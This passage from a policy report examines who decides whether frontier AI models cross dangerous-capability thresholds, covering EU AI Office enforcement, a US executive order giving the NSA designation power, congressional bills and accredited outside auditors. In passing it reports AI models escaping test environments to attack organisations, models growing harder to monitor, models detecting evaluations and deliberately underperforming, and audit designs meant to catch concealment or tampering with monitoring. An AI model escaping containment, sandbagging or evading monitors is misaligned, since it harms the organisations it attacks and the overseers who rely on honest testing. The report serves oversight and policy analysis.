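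For these systems, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. It can also order a company to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company resists. These powers do not extend to models as such, so the Office could enter a company's offices to investigate its chatbot, but would have to rely on requests for information and access to investigate the model inside it.

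The difference may matter less in practice than in law. The Omnibus limits the use of information from an inspection to the purposes of the AI Act, which include designating a model. If inspectors looking into a chatbot found unpublished test results for the model behind it, the Commission could arguably use those results to designate the model. It would still need grounds to investigate the chatbot, and it has fewer for now because the Omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

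### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the year before in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office called each one a "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the Omnibus uses similar words for a request that a company may decline to answer, but Article 91 requires the developer of a model to supply what the Commission asks for.

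Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about the duties specific to those models. The Office must therefore have had its own record of which companies developed them, presumably from their notifications. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Office's enforcement work in late November without mentioning a designation or a published list. A newsletter devoted to the Act would be likely to report the first of either, so the Office has probably not yet designated a model against its developer's wishes.

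The Commission's best-known enforcement work concerns two incidents from the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts some research before a model's release.

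The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

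These inquiries are about how companies manage risk, and nobody seems to dispute that their leading models belong in the class. They are more relevant to the Commission's access to information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Commission may also be late to learn of a dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm.

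The AI Office has since opened other channels through which the public can file complaints, people who work with AI developers can report wrongdoing confidentially, and companies that build on a model can report its developer. These could bring the Commission evidence of a model that nobody had notified it about. A report from an employee who knew that the developer had suppressed the invented model's best hacking results would be especially useful, because a document request works best when the Commission knows what to ask for.

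### Staff and speed

The unit that took on the new powers in August had 36 people, according to Stan. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure from late September of about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit, probably the same team after a little hiring. That is roughly one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above the compute threshold in June 2025, and AISI took five months to build a single test network.

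A small team can still process notifications, which mostly involves checking a compute figure and reading the developer's arguments. Designating a model on the Commission's own initiative takes far more work, because staff have to notice the model, obtain evidence that it matches the most advanced ones, and write a decision that will survive a legal challenge from a company with more engineers and lawyers. The Czech website AI Founders, in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), expects a unit of this size to enforce selectively and mostly in response to complaints. It also reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to expand the unit to 160 people by 2030.

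In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, and to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. A developer that under-reports its training compute can stay below the threshold without having to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class.

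Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He blames the Commission's working methods, which he considers unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. The New York Times found that worries about European competitiveness had also slowed the Act's implementation. The Commission has to answer to governments that want AI investment, and it may hesitate to impose a burden that other countries do not, although it does not profit when a model stays out of the class, as a developer might.

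Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has answered that the EU will keep enforcing its rules, and has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. That cooperation could give the Commission test results it lacks the staff to produce. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise to enforce the Act within a reasonable time. But the requirement is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so the Office will get those staff only if the Parliament and the member states agree to fund them.

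## Designation by the United States government

The United States also has a system of designation, which is narrower and much more secret than the EU's. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order covers one kind of capability, attacking computer systems, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks.

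### What the order sets up

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring models to the government. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency responsible for securing civilian government systems) led the work.

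The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The director seems both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it, though the order is unclear about the second role. It mentions determining the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which read strictly covers setting the level but not finding that a particular model has reached it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as covering both, and the order doesn't assign the finding to anyone else. In the EU, legislators set the initial compute threshold and listed the criteria, and the Commission applies them.

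Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive it before the public launch, possibly long before. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

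The NSA would need its benchmarks ready before a model arrived, because thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but not to build a network like AISI's.

### What follows from a designation

Designation has almost no legal effect. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer can decline to submit a model, and can release a designated one without waiting for the government to finish. Designation does not oblige anyone to add safeguards or report incidents, and there is no fine. The three states do impose duties, but they base them on a compute figure instead of measuring capability as the federal government does.

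Designation could bring a developer customers, because the order directs CISA to help public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designation could also help the companies chosen as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered market in which some firms get the most capable models before their competitors.

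The review itself may burden developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that the developer's own employees would have limited access to the models. A month of these restrictions could be expensive for a company that uses its unreleased models to do research.

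Participation may also be less voluntary in practice than it is formally. Ropes & Gray expects that a framework with broad participation could become a standard of care, and that companies that stay out could face informal pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had described a bill requiring approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does, in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

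The government can also put pressure on developers in other ways. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. A judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. Anthropic had a separate dispute with the administration over export controls, and the administration has since lifted the restrictions that affected access to Mythos 5. A developer would reasonably consider both disputes when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

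A developer cannot use the order to challenge a designation, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The secrecy of the evidence would hinder a challenge on any other grounds.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The day after the announcement, the administration met with those three, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to go through the final version, and the companies agreed to the arrangement.

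The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, which does little to explain why the framework should be withheld. There is a good argument for hiding test questions, because a developer could train its model on them. There may also be one for hiding the threshold, because foreign governments could learn from it which abilities worry American officials. Neither argument applies to the procedure. Publishing who reviews a model, how long they have and how they protect the developer's trade secrets would not help anyone cheat.

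Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to Nolan's account, it covers models that are closed (available only through their developer), state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said the last two terms were not clearly defined. Companies were told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and a mix of administration officials would review them. This seems inconsistent with the order, in which one named official applies a threshold for cyber capability. Perhaps the director makes the formal finding and others handle the rest of the review, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the framework's text.

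Smaller developers complain that the government settled these terms with a handful of dominant companies. Their main worry is that the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and modify. Some companies that make these models don't know whether they could submit one, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

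Excluding open-weight models also has advantages for their developers, who avoid a month of government access. The exclusion is harder to defend on security grounds, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model or add safeguards to copies that other people hold. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release strong models in this form, though a voluntary American framework would probably not have persuaded them to take part.

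Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, objected on behalf of the public that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Ropes & Gray also sees a problem for developers, who may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. It adds that nobody can comment on the criteria, although people usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

No model is publicly known to have been designated. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke about the programme at a conference in August but did not name the companies in discussions with the agency, or say whether any had let it see an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The order does not require the government to announce a designation, so it may have designated models since he spoke.

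The threshold is secret, so outsiders can only guess which models meet it. The two Astra models are obvious candidates, given OpenAI's Critical rating and their success on AISI's network. Anthropic's Mythos is another, as the company withheld the first version from public release because that version could find and exploit unknown flaws.

### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous in the hands of a hacker. It looks for weaknesses in foreign networks and tests the defences of American ones, so it knows what real targets look like and which attacks are already common. The word "hardened" is vague in OpenAI's threshold, and the NSA could give it a concrete meaning by building its tests around systems that it protects. It could also include flaws in the tests that the public doesn't know about.

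Secrecy also improves the tests. A classified benchmark is much less likely than a public one to leak into training data, and a developer can't tune a model to score just below a threshold the developer doesn't know.

The NSA's weakness as a decider is that it wants to use the models itself. Kosiba told the conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access. The agency is already experimenting with versions of Mythos to test American defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the New York Times, as cited by Defense One. Under a national security directive, also from June, defence and intelligence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

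The agency gets early access to a model by designating it, so it has a reason to designate models generously. This does little harm to developers while access is voluntary, but it would matter a great deal if Congress attached duties to designation. The agency might also be slow to support restrictions on a model it found useful. A developer in Anthropic's position also has to hand its model to part of a department it is in litigation with.

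The NSA has no special knowledge of some risks that worry legislators, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Ropes & Gray also raises a problem for foreign developers, since giving a model to an American spy agency for classified tests may raise security concerns in their own countries.

The main civilian alternative is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It already tests models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a news report reposted by longform.social (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations that have earned the trust of industry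 and government.

CAISI's problem is a lack of money. The Federation, which is campaigning for a better-funded national centre, estimates CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's and calls its funding precarious. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives CAISI's appropriation as $15 million. It proposes $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale.

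These sums would determine how much a civilian finding was worth. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, observes that a requirement to pass through CAISI is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The AI Office in Brussels has the same difficulty.

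Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, argues that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency normally publishes its draft rules, takes comments and answers to committees that meet in public. But this doesn't guarantee openness, and according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill that Trahan co-sponsored in July would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. The public would know the standard and who decides whether a model meets it, but not necessarily the evidence about a particular model.

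Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal for the Energy Department to run standardised tests, some of them classified, on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department is used to handling secrets because it runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories, and it has less use than the NSA for a model that can break into foreign networks.

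Another option is for the NSA to run its secret tests and report the results to a civilian agency, which would make the determination under a published standard and give its reasons. This would keep most of the NSA's expertise while removing its power to decide which models it sees early. The order instead leaves the determination to the NSA's director. It gives NIST's director a consulting role when officials design the process, but doesn't list NIST among the bodies that the NSA's director consults about the determination.

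### The proposals before Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth text. All of them rely on the Commerce Department, a civilian department, rather than the NSA. They differ on who should test a model and who makes the final decision on its release.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who decides whether to stop it | What the decider needs |
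|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | A finding that the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standard to measure it against |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | No finding of danger: the developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the company | The commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger, with government-set standards that models must meet |
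| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department asks it to | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

The original FRONTIER Act uses the amount of computation spent on training to determine which models it covers, and addresses capability later. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill with Lori Trahan and others on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

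Capability is judged afterwards, when independent assessors report to an official in the Commerce Department. Trahan's revised version adds the power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues note that it remains the least prescriptive of the three bills. Obernolte has not put his name to it.

Schiff's bill, introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, relies on the same kind of outside tester but treats unclear evidence differently. The FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless the government finds it dangerous, while the MONITOR Act keeps it off the market until the government approves it, so an inconclusive test delays its release. Frontier developers may start using independent testers before either bill passes, because the White House has told them to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

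The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would have the government test models. Government evaluators would test them before a company used them internally and before it released them. The bill's sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs' office, Jacobs complains that companies now write their own rules, and Maloy emphasises clear rules and "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

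Placing evaluators inside companies would help assess capabilities that are hard to see from outside. The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Applying such a limit requires measuring that growth, and much of the evidence is in the company's internal records.

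The small number of frontier laboratories also makes government testing more practical. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five and suggests that, at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. However, evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views.

Government testers still need a standard to test against. In September, twenty organisations signed a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November, also proposes that the government set hazard levels. These would replace the thresholds that each developer now writes for itself, but someone would still have to decide which level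 a given model had reached.

Anthropic's draft would make it much harder for the government to act. Politico obtained the text in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The government could block a model only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

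The department could not stop the model on that report alone. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it available.

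Calvin's objection is a little overstated, since the danger to the public is what the department would have to prove. Having a judge decide also has an advantage, because a court is independent of both the developer and the administration, and Anthropic has itself displeased a government department. But a judge with no technical staff would have to reassess disputed test results while the next model was already in training. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the parts of the draft that override state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

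Astra illustrates how much it could matter who decides and by what standard. The NSA's director could designate it now based on a secret benchmark, but the designation would impose no obligations on OpenAI. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen the first worrying results in August, and the commerce secretary could have blocked the release if the danger seemed unacceptable.

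Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to show a court that more than $1 billion in damage was imminent. AISI's tests would have been weak evidence of that because they were run without safeguards on an undefended network. OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed out that the public version had safeguards, and the court might well have agreed that the harm was not imminent.

The SAFE AI Act's main defect is its slow timetable. Most of it, apart from emergency powers for the commerce secretary, would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, routine government testing would begin around September 2028. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months.

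## Certification by accredited outside auditors

Two of the bills before Congress would leave the testing of frontier models to private organisations. Other industries have long relied on outside checks, such as private firms that certify medical devices for sale in Europe and accountants who audit the books of listed companies. A public authority accredits an organisation by formally recognising it as competent and independent enough for the work, and the organisation's findings then have legal effect.

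No AI law in force yet requires an accredited body to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This section therefore draws on other industries, proposals, and the first laws that require audits of AI companies.

### From accreditation to a legal finding

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can take over a hardened company network unaided. A public authority keeps a list of accredited auditors, and someone chooses and pays one of them to assess a new model. The developer gives the auditor its own test results and access to the model. The auditor then issues a finding on whether the model has crossed the legal threshold, which takes effect either automatically or once the authority confirms it.

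Certification by outside auditors can fail at every stage. The authority may check an auditor's qualifications once and never review its work. If the authority sets very strict qualifications, only two or three auditors may meet them, and it may be unable to suspend one without delaying every release. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. It can also hand over an outdated version of the model, leave the safety filters on, or allow only three days for testing. If the standard doesn't define "hardened", two honest auditors can reach opposite findings. The authority may also file the report without reading it, or keep relying on it after the developer has changed the model.

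A process audit checks whether a company did what the law or its own policy requires, while a capability determination establishes what the model can do. For example, a developer's policy might require it to test whether a model can take over a network within a small token budget. If the developer runs the test and truthfully reports that the model failed, a process auditor would approve, even if the model could take over the network with a larger budget.

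### Boeing and PIP

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work, and Boeing's employees did much of it for the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, considerably more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. MCAS later forced down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that such delegation creates dangerous conflicts of interest and that auditors should not rely on a company's own assurances.

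An outside certifier avoids the first problem but not necessarily the second. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm recognised under EU law, had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

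The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records unless they had evidence of a defect. Patients assumed that somebody had checked the product, but TÜV Rheinland had been auditing a process. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

### The Gujarat experiment

These cases show that certifiers can fail, but not how much of the failure comes from how they are hired. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to commission an annual audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's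 waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The system's rules included strong safeguards. The regulator certified every audit team and reviewed its certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

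The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen. Half took place within ten days of the audit visit.
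- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which measures how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 90 units of a pollutant, the back-check found 120 and the standard deviation was 60, the score was −0.5. The researchers averaged the scores for six water pollutants, did the same for three air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. Zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks overall, and a negative score meant the auditor had made the plant look cleaner than it was.

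The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment was still 45,000, so the scheme rewarded accuracy without costing more.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard, and suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

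About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report exposed them to the greatest risk.

Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced one another. With back-checks alone, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and with random assignment alone, an auditor would still have reason to invent readings if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The reform did not get more plants to take part, and roughly three in ten filed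 no audit under either set of rules.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The Gujarat study cautions that its results may not apply to other sectors. The finding about individual firms is still likely to hold for AI, because it concerns how auditors earn their living and has little to do with pollution. It is also a warning about accreditation, because auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though every one of them held a certificate that the regulator could withdraw.

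Back-checks would be harder to copy for AI. Two competent teams measuring the same waste pipe should get similar readings, but two teams testing the same model may get different results because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. An AI back-check is therefore most informative when the second team finds a capability that the first one missed. If the second team fails where the first succeeded, the first may have done better work. Gujarat's pay formula would penalise the first team anyway, because it rewards agreement with the back-check. A formula for AI should instead penalise missed capabilities and require auditors to demonstrate the ones they report.

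There are also far fewer companies to audit. A random 20% sample works for hundreds of plants, but with about five frontier developers it would leave most of the important models unchecked. The authority could afford to back-check every model. If five developers each released four major models a year, testing all 20 would cost $12 million at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for the lightest kind of audit. Repeating every test would double that to $24 million. A levy to cover the total would come to $4.8 million a year per developer, less than 1% of the revenue at which the state laws count a developer as large.

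Even if AI auditors were paid centrally, they might favour a developer in the hope of a job or consulting work, and frontier developers have much more to offer than Gujarat's small and medium-sized plants. The subject of an audit may also behave differently when watched. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, and AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

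Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was known to punish serious violations. An AI developer has much less reason to change if an audit leads to no penalty or duty.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers comes from Brundage and colleagues, who published it in January 2026. They want private auditors to do the work under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that private auditing without public oversight could become "compliance theater". Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might carry out such audits.

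The plan defines four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
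| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
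| 4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and verified hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first level 1 audits. When they wrote, they considered level 3 very difficult to achieve and level 4 infeasible.

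Level 1 seems too weak to settle a dispute over whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because it can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, looks for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and confirms that the tested model is the one in use. But this takes months, so the developer could release a successor before the audit is finished.

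Under the proposal, each certificate would name the model version, its safeguards and how the developer offers it to users. A material change to any of these would downgrade the certificate until the auditor completed a review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

Some proponents of outside audits want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of its best-known product can miss a riskier model that only staff use. A company-wide audit would also help in applying capability thresholds, since an auditor who sees records of the company's computing use can ask about models that nobody submitted for testing.

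Auditors would need incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions, as well as versions of the model without safeguards. They would run their tests where the developer could not watch, so that the developer could not train its next model to pass them. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it.

Auditors might have to work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices to protect the developer's secrets. In one trial, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute used secure hardware designed to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. So far this approach has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

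The independence rules come mostly from financial auditing. The lead auditor could not own shares in the developer. Auditors would have to wait before joining a company they had audited, as would developers' employees before moving into auditing. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate from auditing, and their fees could not depend on the audit's result.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often consider this reliance risky when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees and no other business would earn 20% from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15%. The paper suggests that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other kinds of work.

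Even a fixed fee is not enough if the auditor fears losing the next contract, so the paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee company auditors. This body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What Illinois requires

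Illinois's SB 315, named the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

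According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. This is a stronger right than outside evaluators usually have today. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

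The state may see less than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably seek the full report in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation based on the redacted version.

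The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift from making companies describe their risk management to making them show that it works. It compares the audits to those the EU requires of large online platforms. Outside audits are an advance on self-reporting, and an auditor with internal documents might well discover that a company had skipped a promised test or misreported a result.

But the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to interpret the framework's ambiguous wording while working for a developer that could hire another auditor the following year.

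### The White House Accord

Federal plans for outside auditors start earlier but have no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers that companies should have under the accord: controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees everything.

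The two-page accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

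The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably use. This gives the auditors a chance to influence the standards, but it also lets a company agree terms with an auditor before it is clear what counts as a failure. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

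Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Under the accord, as under the Illinois law, an outsider judges a company's controls. An auditor could report that a company monitors its models' hacking ability well without deciding whether any model has crossed a threshold.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed something closer to certifying the models themselves. In July 2026 he called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Three days after Hassabis's call, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,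 had been involved in developing.

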